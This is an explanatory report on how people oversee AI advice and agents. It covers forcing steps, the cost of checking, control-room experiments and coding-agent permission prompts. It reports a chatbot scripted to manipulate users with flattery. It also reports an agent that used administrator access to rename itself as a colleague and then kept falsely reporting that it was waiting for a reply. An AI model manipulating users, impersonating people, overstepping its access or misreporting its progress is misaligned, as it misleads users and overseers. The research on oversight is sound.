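Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings about a chatbot's manipulation work better when people have to respond to them. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. In some versions, separate software monitored the chat and showed a warning when it detected manipulation. Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. With warnings during the chat, this fell to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly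 from either of the other two.

With only about 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of writing, in either direction. But it shows that a well-timed warning can work even when people don't have to respond to it. Although participants could flag manipulative messages, 80% never did, so judging the warnings by the number of flags would have wrongly suggested that they had no effect.

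### Making advice cheap to check

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explored this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation: the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

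In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a line to see whether it crosses a wall, whereas solving a small maze is almost as easy as checking the route.

Later experiments in the series varied the explanation and the reward. Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. Others saw a highlighted route that changed colour after it hit a wall. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

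Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, though not necessarily consciously. In a simplified form, a person will tend to check AI advice when:

chance that the AI is wrong × benefit of correcting it > effort of checking

Suppose catching an error saves a reviewer 20 minutes of trouble later. If the AI errs one time in ten, it is worth spending up to two minutes checking each output, but if it errs one time in 200, checking is worth only six seconds. A patient harmed by that error would want the reviewer to spend far longer, but the reviewer decides by weighing the effort of checking against the benefits they feel. An employer can therefore encourage checking by making it easier or by rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch.

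The main limit of the maze experiments is that most AI advice can't be checked as easily as a path against a maze's walls. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong explanation revealed the error. When a sepsis model gives a false alarm, its explanation may list a fast heart rate and an abnormal blood test, just as it would for a patient who has sepsis. A nurse can read the list in seconds but has to examine the patient to find out whether the model is right.

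Designers can also combine explanations with forcing by leaving part of the explanation out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Participants got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. The partial explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with none, but the full explanation worked better. This may be because the full explanation lets people see the error, while a partial one makes them work harder with less of the information they need to find it.

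### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they start a longer task, which lets people catch misunderstandings early. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps for reviewing such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing almost 1,000 words of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

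Participants first judged whether the output was ready to use. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the output again.

Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase cognitive load. Perhaps it makes people return to the original request and notice missing or irrelevant steps, while the what-if question lets them take the rest of the plan for granted. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, however, so a company that surveyed its users to choose between the two would probably pick the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining the exercises may be ineffective or even harmful.

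Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback on the AI's work, so they had more reason to check it than people in many jobs do. All the planted errors were in the plans, but an AI can also carry out a sound plan badly, which questions about the plan would not reveal. Checking an agent's work as it carries out a plan is harder than checking the plan itself.

### Letting clinicians explore

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing steps make people think about the AI's recommendation but don't give them information that would help them weigh the alternatives. Another approach is to let people explore the evidence themselves.

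*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a dashboard for kidney patients and for pregnant women at risk of giving birth early. It plots how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit and lists the factors that most affected the score. Clinicians can open each factor to see its history. The dashboard also compares the patient with others and shows a recommendation written by a language model. Clinicians had told the developers early on that a risk score alone wasn't enough, because they wanted to see how the disease had progressed.

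Sixteen clinicians tried the AICare dashboard in a study that compared each person's work with and without it. Senior clinicians opened more of the data and used it to challenge the AI's reasoning. Junior clinicians interacted with the dashboard less and used it to structure their analysis, so for them it worked somewhat like a guided workflow. Clinicians who follow the dashboard's structure this way may overlook whatever it leaves out.

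Clinicians reported a lower workload and more confidence with AICare, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. This is a mixed result, because more confident clinicians may be less inclined to seek a second opinion even when they are no more accurate. The time taken didn't differ significantly overall, though senior clinicians took slightly longer. The study had 16 participants from two specialties, so the contrast between juniors and seniors is plausible but needs further testing.

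*Engaging with AI* (2025), by Zichen Chen, Yunhao Luo and Misha Sra, reports an experiment in which 108 people made decisions about managing diabetes with several kinds of AI support. People did better when they saw the AI's confidence or a text explanation. Having to give feedback or answer the AI's questions made them reflect more, but the extra effort often made their decisions worse. AICare's users could choose how much to explore, which may be why their workload fell. But they were clinicians working in their own specialty, so comparing the two studies can't show whether optional exploration is better than compulsory questions.

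### Asking for advice or answering first

One forcing step in the meal experiment required people to click a button to see the advice. This can reduce blind acceptance, because someone who has to ask for advice has at least started to think about the problem. But it also means people never see some of the advice. This happened with the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians in Nairobi often skipped when a case looked familiar.

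An invented example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that over 1,000 cases, good advice could correct 150 of a doctor's mistakes, while bad advice could mislead her in 80 cases that she would otherwise get right. If the advice always appears, she accepts 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. That corrects 120 mistakes and causes 48, for a net gain of 72. If she has to ask for the advice, she asks in half of the cases and thinks more carefully, so she still accepts 80% of the good advice she sees but only 40% of the bad. The advice then corrects 60 mistakes and causes 16, for a net gain of 44.

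The button cuts the harm by two-thirds, but the doctor still does better with automatic advice. If bad advice were twice as common, she would do slightly better with the button, by 28 to 24. Requesting advice therefore makes more sense when the AI is unreliable. The example also favors the button because it assumes that the doctor's requests are spread evenly over the cases, whereas in practice she is least likely to ask when she is confidently wrong.

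Asking people for their own answer first avoids this problem, because the advice then appears in every case. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after making their own decision. AI Consult's second version is similar, because it shows a warning about a diagnosis only after the clinician has entered one.

If the software stores both answers, this order also lets a hospital count how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. When people see the advice first, the hospital can't tell what they would have decided without it.

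When an interface withholds the AI's advice until reviewers enter their own answer, a hurried reviewer can enter anything just to see the advice, and a careful one may become attached to her first answer and defend it. Both problems are hard to detect from the records. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure how much people think when they use these tools. They propose a questionnaire, which would depend on people reporting their own effort accurately.

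Forcing steps also take time. Adding 30 seconds to each of 200 outputs a day adds 100 minutes of work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The software would then have to predict which cases those are. It could use the AI's own uncertainty, but that would miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

### Which answer takes less effort?

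An interface can discourage checking by making it harder to disagree than to agree. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for action by immigration officials. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the *Guardian*'s November 2024 report on the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, while one who accepts it only has to click a button and confirm that the case is up to date on other systems.

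The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based system that doesn't learn from data, and says that officials review every recommendation. People can defer to fixed rules as readily as to a learned model, so whether IPIC learns from data matters little here. The manuals describe what officials have to do, but they can't show whether the extra work changed any decisions. The Home Office could test this by varying the required work between teams and comparing how often each team accepts recommendations that later turn out to be wrong.

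A compulsory explanation probably has some effect, because it makes disagreeing with the AI more work. In the meal and maze experiments, people accepted a lot of wrong advice even though disagreeing took no more clicks than agreeing. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that people working under time pressure and productivity targets become worse at catching errors when questioning the system is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

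Suppose an official reviews 100 recommendations a day, ten of them are wrong, and he must spend two minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting all ten would take only 20 minutes, but he saves two minutes each time he lets one through. He is most likely to do that when he has a doubt he can't easily put into words, and a second look could be valuable in those cases.

Asking officials to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation helps developers find the tool's weaknesses and makes it harder for officials to override it out of prejudice. But officials can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, and developers learn little from these explanations about errors that everyone accepts.

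In hospitals, rejecting an AI tool's advice often takes less work than accepting it. A nurse who answers a COMPOSER alert by saying that she will notify the doctor then has to do it, while answering "no infection suspected" requires nothing more. Designers have to count the work that follows the click as well to see which answer their interface makes easier.

The Home Office could equalise the effort by requiring an explanation for every acceptance too, but in this example that would add three hours a day, and officials would soon resort to stock phrases. It could instead require explanations for a random tenth of all decisions, both acceptances and rejections. That would take about 20 minutes a day, the same as explaining ten rejections. It would favour neither answer, provided that the request appeared only after the official had decided and he couldn't change his answer to avoid it. Officials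 could pick a reason from a short list for every other decision, whether an acceptance or a rejection.

Some decisions affect people seriously enough that they should always be explained in writing. If an official had to explain every decision to take enforcement action, whether or not the tool had recommended it, the extra effort would go to the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

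## What do control-room experiments show about procedures, displays and AI advice?

The operator of a chemical plant or nuclear reactor has to track hundreds of measurements that change together, whereas an immigration official can finish one file before opening the next. Automatic controllers normally hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. When a measurement drifts too far, an alarm sounds. The operator acknowledges it, works out the cause, and follows a written procedure to bring the plant back to normal or shut it down. A failed pump affects everything downstream of it, so a single fault can set off dozens of alarms, which engineers call an alarm flood.

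Control rooms combine a guided workflow with a dashboard. The workflow is a computer-based procedure that takes the operator through the response step by step. Simple versions only put the written text on a screen. More advanced ones also fetch the measurements each step needs, check whether its conditions hold, and track which step the operator is on. The dashboard is an overview display, usually a diagram of the whole plant with recent trends. Operators have to divide their attention between following the procedure and watching the plant.

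### Four versions of one control room

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each of four set-ups was used by 23 people. The first had a list of alarms, all in white, and a paper booklet of procedures. The second coloured the alarms red, orange or yellow by priority. The third also moved the procedures to a screen, where participants clicked on a section of the plant and then on an alarm to find the steps. The fourth added a box of AI advice.

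Participants had to look up the on-screen procedures (a pull system), while the AI box presented its advice without being asked (a push system). The box detected a fault, often before any alarm sounded, and showed the cause and only the steps the current situation required. A button in the box blinked whenever the advice changed, and participants were supposed to click it before following the advice.

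After about 45 minutes of training, all participants faced the same three faults, from easiest to hardest. The first two involved a methanol tank that needs a steady supply of nitrogen to keep its pressure up. If the pressure drops too far, air can leak in and form a flammable mixture. In the first, the automatic pressure controller failed and participants had to set the nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so they had to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down the pump that was emptying the tank. The third was a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. Participants couldn't repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a colleague fixed it on site.

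In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the simulator's logs for 87 of the participants. Each set-up added one feature to the previous set-up, so they could estimate each added feature's effect by comparing groups with consecutive set-ups.

| Feature added | Effect in the two tank faults | Effect in the reactor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms coloured by priority | Little change | Fewer failures; reactor stayed safe for longer |
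| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response in the easiest fault; otherwise little change | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | More alarms acknowledged; no significant change in failures |

Colouring the alarms helped most when there were many of them. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference: only three of the 31 comparisons between the paper and screen groups were statistically significant, and chance would produce one or two. Participants didn't clearly prefer the screen either. In the nitrogen-supply fault, the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures gave the procedures an average rating of 4.57, compared with 4.15 from the group with on-screen procedures.

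The AI advice had a much clearer effect in the tank faults, where 14 of the 24 comparisons were significant. In the nitrogen-supply fault, it also led to less serious consequences. But the share of participants who failed didn't differ significantly in any scenario. The gain in overall performance in the tank faults is also mostly the same as the gain in recovery time, because Amazu and colleagues rated overall performance by recovery time and counted the fastest quarter as "optimal".

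Some of the time saved may also come from the AI's early warning rather than its guidance. Response time was measured from the start of the fault, and participants without the AI often had no reason to act until an alarm sounded. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that got the early warning but had to look up the procedure.

### Less effort, and perhaps less awareness

For the same experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares participants who had AI advice with those who had only on-screen procedures. On average, the AI group reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire but scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening in the plant. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, but its results section reports a decrease.)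 *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) suggests that operators may lose awareness as they become too dependent on the system's guidance.

That is plausible, but neither measure tests it well. For one, researchers questioned participants while they worked and scored the answers from 1 to 5. They asked participants without AI which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off, but asked the AI group what the advice was about and whether it was clear. The two groups' scores therefore partly reflect different questions.

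The other measure is a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which combines people's ratings of their own understanding, the demands of the situation, and the attention they gave it:

Awareness = understanding − (demand − attention)

Suppose a participant without AI rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and attention at 20, for a score of 23. With AI advice, she understands the plant just as well and again rates understanding at 15. But the job is easier and takes less concentration, so she rates demand at 10 and attention at 15, and her score falls to 20. The formula counts her lower effort as lower awareness. The lower score could be a fair warning if she has stopped watching the plant, but it could also mean that the tool has made her work easier, as intended.

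Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. Abbas and colleagues found that during critical alarms, people with AI advice looked mainly at the suggestion box and the control they had to adjust, and made smaller eye movements. This fits the idea that advice narrows an operator's view. However, Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in how many diagrams of plant sections the two groups opened. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since someone who opens fewer diagrams may know where to look or may have stopped checking.

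The experiment couldn't show whether lower awareness does harm, because the AI's advice was designed to be right. Abbas and colleagues treated its recommended settings as the best available and measured how far participants strayed from them. An operator who followed the advice without understanding it would therefore do well, and any harm from lower awareness would appear only when the advice was wrong.

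### Why the AI helped least in the emergency

During the alarm flood in the reactor fault, the AI's advice helped little, apparently because participants couldn't carry it out. The AI recommended large, frequent changes to the cooling, which participants had to make by hand while alarms kept going off. The AI group reported a higher workload and was less accurate than in the tank faults. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software take over in such cases or having operators manage without precise recommendations.

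The reactor fault also shows how a performance measure can mislead. Participants with white alarms scored better for "accuracy" than those with coloured alarms, yet more of them let the reactor overheat. Accuracy meant how close a participant's setting was to the middle of the range in the written procedure. That target stayed fixed even though the reactor needed constant adjustment. A manager who judged operators by how closely they followed the procedure would have rewarded the group in which more people let the reactor overheat.

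Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe mistakes whose causes aren't recorded in the logs. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, although it was on one of the three screens in front of them. Others skipped important steps or forgot to acknowledge the advice. During the reactor fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. Telling operators to ignore an alarm may not help much while it is still on the screen.

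Some participants tried to follow both the AI's short version and the full on-screen procedure, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Others used the AI only when they had no time for the full procedure. An interface that offers two sets of instructions should therefore show how they correspond, for example by highlighting the AI's steps in the full text.

One participant shut down the plant by accident because the emergency button was the same blue as the button for closing a window.

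### When one step fills the screen

In a nuclear control room, a supervisor typically reads the procedure aloud while other operators check the instruments and work the controls. Software can take over much of the checking and keep track of the current step. In 1995, Sharolyn Converse tested such software with eight two-person teams of licensed operators at a scaled-down reactor facility. In accident scenarios, the teams made half as many errors with a computer-based procedure as with a paper one, but they took longer to start the procedure. Their workload ratings did not differ consistently between the two.

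Software can also help operators choose the right procedure, which is hard when several faults cause similar alarms. Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students identified abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. With decision support, they made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and reported less mental effort. The experiment didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the support also weakened their grasp of the plant.

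There are good reasons to suspect that operators sometimes lose track of the plant when software guides them through a procedure. A paper procedure might require an operator to check whether the tank pressure is above a certain value. The operator has to look at the gauge, and may notice that the one beside it is falling. If the software reads the pressure and ticks off the step, the operator doesn't need to look at either gauge. In a 2000 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, John O'Hara and colleagues warned of a "keyhole effect", in which operators see the plant through a small window and lose track of the rest. They can also lose their place in the procedure, because they can't spread the pages out on a desk.

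Crews may also talk less when they use computer-based procedures. Emilie Roth and O'Hara studied crews that were learning such a system and reported in 2002 that supervisors could work through the steps with less help from the other operators. This freed the others to watch the plant, but they no longer learned what the supervisor was doing just by taking part, so crew members had to make a deliberate effort to keep each other informed.

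### Bad readings and wrong procedures

The narrow view is most dangerous when the information in it is wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators took more than two hours to stop the leak. A computer-based procedure that used the same signal to check whether the valve was closed would have marked the step complete and gone on to the next one.

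Paper procedures didn't protect the operators at Three Mile Island either. They needed a reason to doubt the light that indicated the valve was closed. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was such a reason, but they explained it away. A better procedure screen would show that temperature next to the valve's reported position and prompt the operator to resolve the conflict.

A display can also freeze. In 2005, fuel overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England and exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so operators saw a steady level while fuel kept flowing in. Amazu and colleagues add that overlapping windows on the operators' screen hid critical alarms and that the procedures for filling the tank lacked detail. A steady number looks reassuring, so a screen should show when a reading last changed. Software could also have checked the level against the flow, because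 the level must rise when fuel enters a tank and none leaves.

An operator can have correct readings and still follow the wrong procedure for the fault. In the formaldehyde experiment, some participants with unranked alarms chose the wrong procedure and realised their mistake only after it had failed to solve the problem. A computer-based procedure can make this mistake harder to notice by confirming that the operator has completed each step correctly. It also needs to check the result, for example by prompting the operator to reconsider the diagnosis if the pressure is still falling after two minutes.

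Nuclear plants also rely on people for this. After Three Mile Island, American plants added an adviser to each shift who can watch vital functions such as core cooling, whichever procedure the crew is following. The adviser can look for signs that the crew is solving the wrong problem while someone else concentrates on the next step.

### How to show an AI's diagnosis

An AI that recommends an action usually has to combine a diagnosis with a judgement about what is at stake. In the formaldehyde plant, the AI used an influence diagram, a model of how faults, measurements and actions affect one another. It chose the action with the highest expected value:

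Expected value of an action = sum over possible faults of (probability of the fault × value of the action if that fault is present)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank pressure is falling and the AI estimates a 70% chance that the controller has failed and a 30% chance that the nitrogen valve is stuck. Adjusting the valve by hand works perfectly if the controller has failed but is useless if the valve is stuck. Switching to the backup supply works in both cases but lowers production somewhat.

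| Action | Value if the controller failed (70%) | Value if the valve is stuck (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the valve by hand | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Switch to the backup | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The AI recommends switching to the backup, although that isn't the best response to the most likely fault. If the screen shows only "switch to backup", the operator may conclude that the valve is stuck and send someone to repair it. If it shows only "controller failure, 70%", the operator may try to adjust a stuck valve. The screen should show the recommendation together with the possible faults, and preferably a quick way to tell the faults apart, such as moving the valve slightly to see whether the flow changes.

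Precise advice can also mislead operators. A separate model in the formaldehyde plant, trained by trial and error in the simulator, calculated an exact setting for each control. The software showed that number only if it fell within the acceptable range from the influence diagram, and otherwise showed just the range. This is a sensible way to avoid false precision, but an operator who sees a range might not realise that the two models' results conflict. The check could also miss errors caused by a stuck gauge, because both models use the plant's measurements and could produce the same wrong answer.

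More detail takes longer to read, which matters when the pressure is falling. In 1995, Eric Horvitz and Matthew Barry proposed choosing what to show NASA's flight controllers by weighing how much a piece of information would improve a decision against the harm caused by the delay. Amazu and colleagues point out that this work didn't include tests with participants. The formaldehyde experiment doesn't show whether alternatives and probabilities help either, because everyone in the AI group saw the same kind of advice box. To find out, researchers would have to vary the box and include some wrong diagnoses.

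### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

People can also get information about a plant by asking a language model. Two studies from May 2026 compared a dashboard with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to search the same factory data.

The smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), had 20 participants, mostly computer-science students. Each did two tasks with the chatbot and two with the graphical interface. Average workload was lower with the chatbot in all four tasks, but the difference was significant in only one. Participants were significantly faster with the chatbot in two tasks and more accurate in one.

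In the larger study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to one of the two interfaces. The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty, the first of which was to find the day with the lowest energy consumption.

| Task | Workload advantage of the chatbot (model's scale) | Accuracy: chatbot / dashboard | Time: chatbot / dashboard |
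|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.74 | 93% / 86% | 81 s / 118 s |
| Medium | 0.91 | 87% / 83% | 209 s / 181 s |
| Hard | 0.78 | 47% / 50% | 380 s / 339 s |

The chatbot's workload advantage more than halved between the easy and hard tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it disappeared, but the confidence interval for the hard task runs from 0.29 to 1.26, so some advantage remained. The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task. Neither interface was significantly more accurate overall or, in a supplementary analysis, on any single task.

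Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot helps people find a single number but is less helpful when they have to compare many. A dashboard shows the numbers side by side, while earlier answers in a chat move up the screen. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may also have caught up partly because they had learned where things were. A newer model would probably do better on the hard task, but comparing ten machines in a long conversation would still be awkward.

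On the hard task, both groups scored about 50%, but the chatbot's users found the work less demanding. This is worrying for oversight because, if people use effort as a sign that they should slow down and check, a chatbot may remove that sign while the task remains just as difficult. The study can't show whether that happened, because it scored people's final decisions and not whether they noticed the chatbot's wrong answers.

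People seemed to recognise the risk. In the smaller study, 15 of the 18 participants with a preference would choose the chatbot when speed mattered, but all 18 with a preference would choose the dashboard when they needed confidence in the answer. Some tested the chatbot by asking the same question again, which is a weak check because a model can repeat its mistake. In the larger study, managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's output alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could verify its answer with another tool.

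A chatbot that only answers questions is also an extreme form of pull delivery. Someone who opens a dashboard to check energy use may notice that a machine has stopped, but a chatbot user finds out only by asking or if the chatbot happens to mention it. One participant in the smaller study thought the dashboard was better for discovering problems they didn't yet know to ask about, and the chatbot was better for specific questions. A chatbot could therefore work well for investigating alerts, provided that something else raises them and each answer links to the data behind it.

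### Less training and no written procedure

The formaldehyde experiment may be a better guide to novices than to the professionals it was meant to represent. Its students had 45 minutes of training, whereas nuclear operators train for years, practise accidents in simulators and follow procedures that engineers have tested. The students are closer to a person checking an AI's decisions on benefit claims, who may have had a day's training and a page of guidance, although the students did know some chemistry.

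The finding about coloured alarms probably carries over most easily, because people need little training to deal with the red ones first. But someone has to decide in advance which problems are urgent. Engineers can do this for a reactor, where overheating is plainly worse than a slow pump. A benefits office would first have to agree whether a wrongly refused claim is worse than a wrongly approved one.

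Step-by-step guidance is harder to transfer to AI oversight. It reduced errors for Converse's operators because engineers had already worked out the right response to each accident. Where nobody knows the right sequence, a guided workflow can make an arbitrary one look official. Designers could guide reviewers through checking the facts without prescribing how to judge the case. For a benefit claim, the software could show the applicant's payslip beside the income figure that the AI used, then ask whether they match. This check is useful even if no procedure can settle the whole claim.

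An office reviewer also has fewer independent sources than a control-room operator. Several instruments in a control room respond to the same fault, so a stuck gauge's reading eventually conflicts with the others. The benefits reviewer may see only a summary written by the same AI that made the recommendation. If the AI misread the payslip, the summary and the recommendation will both contain the mistake. Access to the original payslip gives the reviewer an independent way to check them.

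The reviewer also usually works alone, so nobody is watching the decisions as a whole while she follows the steps. An office could have a colleague check all the week's decisions for patterns such as a sudden rise in refusals from one district. If it can't spare anyone, it could have the reviewer stop after every 20 cases and look at the overview herself. The office could easily use past decisions with known mistakes to test whether this pause catches more errors than reviewing another case in the same time.

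## How should people oversee an AI agent that takes many steps?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching websites, editing files and sending messages, and chooses each action based on the last. A benefits reviewer checks one recommendation at a time, but one request to an agent can lead to dozens of actions, so the person overseeing it has to decide which ones to look at. That person also has no tested procedure to compare the actions with, as a control-room crew does, because the agent works out its procedure as it goes.

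*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early mistake can affect everything an agent does afterward. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find some code. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who checked on the agent halfway through would probably have blamed the delay on a slow colleague.

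In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person who found that evidence in time could have used it. The figures rely on an AI model's annotations. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents notice and fix their own mistakes.

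### Four points at which a person can step in

A person can approve each of the agent's actions, approve a plan before work starts, watch the record of the agent's work as it grows and interrupt the agent, or review the finished work. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for agents that browse the web, offers all four methods. The methods differ on the three design choices that separate guided workflows from dashboards.

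| Way of overseeing | Who starts? | Who sets the order? | Is a response compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The software | The software, as each action comes up | Yes; the agent waits |
| Approving the plan | The software, before work begins | The software asks; the person can edit the steps | Yes; the agent waits |
| Watching and interrupting | The person | The person chooses where to look, but the agent sets the pace | No |
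| Reviewing finished work | The software announces the result; the person opens the record | The person | Usually not |

When a person must approve each action, the agent stops at every step to wait for them. The person can block a payment or a deletion before it happens, but they see one command at a time and may not know what the command is for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites with manipulative designs, found that repeated confirmations were a heavy burden. It recommends that each request show what the agent has inspected, so that people can check the evidence before they agree.

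Having a person approve the plan interrupts them only once, but it misses errors that arise later. Of the 95 failures, 13 began during task setup and 24 during planning, which sometimes happened midway through the run. Even a perfect check of the first plan could therefore have prevented at most about four in ten failures.

Live monitoring could catch many of the rest, since errors tend to occur early, when most of the run is still left to intervene. But people use agents so that they can do something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried Magentic-UI, and eight wanted to leave it running and come back later. Doing so turns live monitoring into final review, which is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

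### What people do with permission requests

How often an agent asks for approval depends on what its developer lets it do without asking. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in 14, crossed the sandbox boundary and would have stopped for a person's approval.

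Users find ways to avoid these stops. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, users can approve an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users remove the restrictions altogether, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same habits among users of its coding agent. Nearly half had written a standing rule about as broad as the "python" rule, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

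Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but OpenAI's automated reviewer approved an even higher share, 99% (713 of the 720 boundary-crossing actions). Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

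Planted errors are a better test. In a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue, though people who approve without reading may also get through more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because more than four in five testers didn't refuse the command even when it appeared early.

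The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew someone was evaluating them, so they may have assumed nothing could go badly wrong. Anthropic also ran the experiment to support a product decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers stopped six. Having a person also review every action would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

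### Do experienced users watch instead?

Approvals are only part of what people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was still to ask about each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

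Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but beginners who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

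The data also don't measure how many mistakes users failed to interrupt. They come from one company's customers, and an AI model classified the reasons. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch from beginning to end, but someone who leaves an agent running for hours can't supervise it that way.

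Human involvement also appears to be less common on complex tasks, where it is harder to provide. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. Some companies may review the work later, which Anthropic's data would not show.

### Looking for mistakes in a long record

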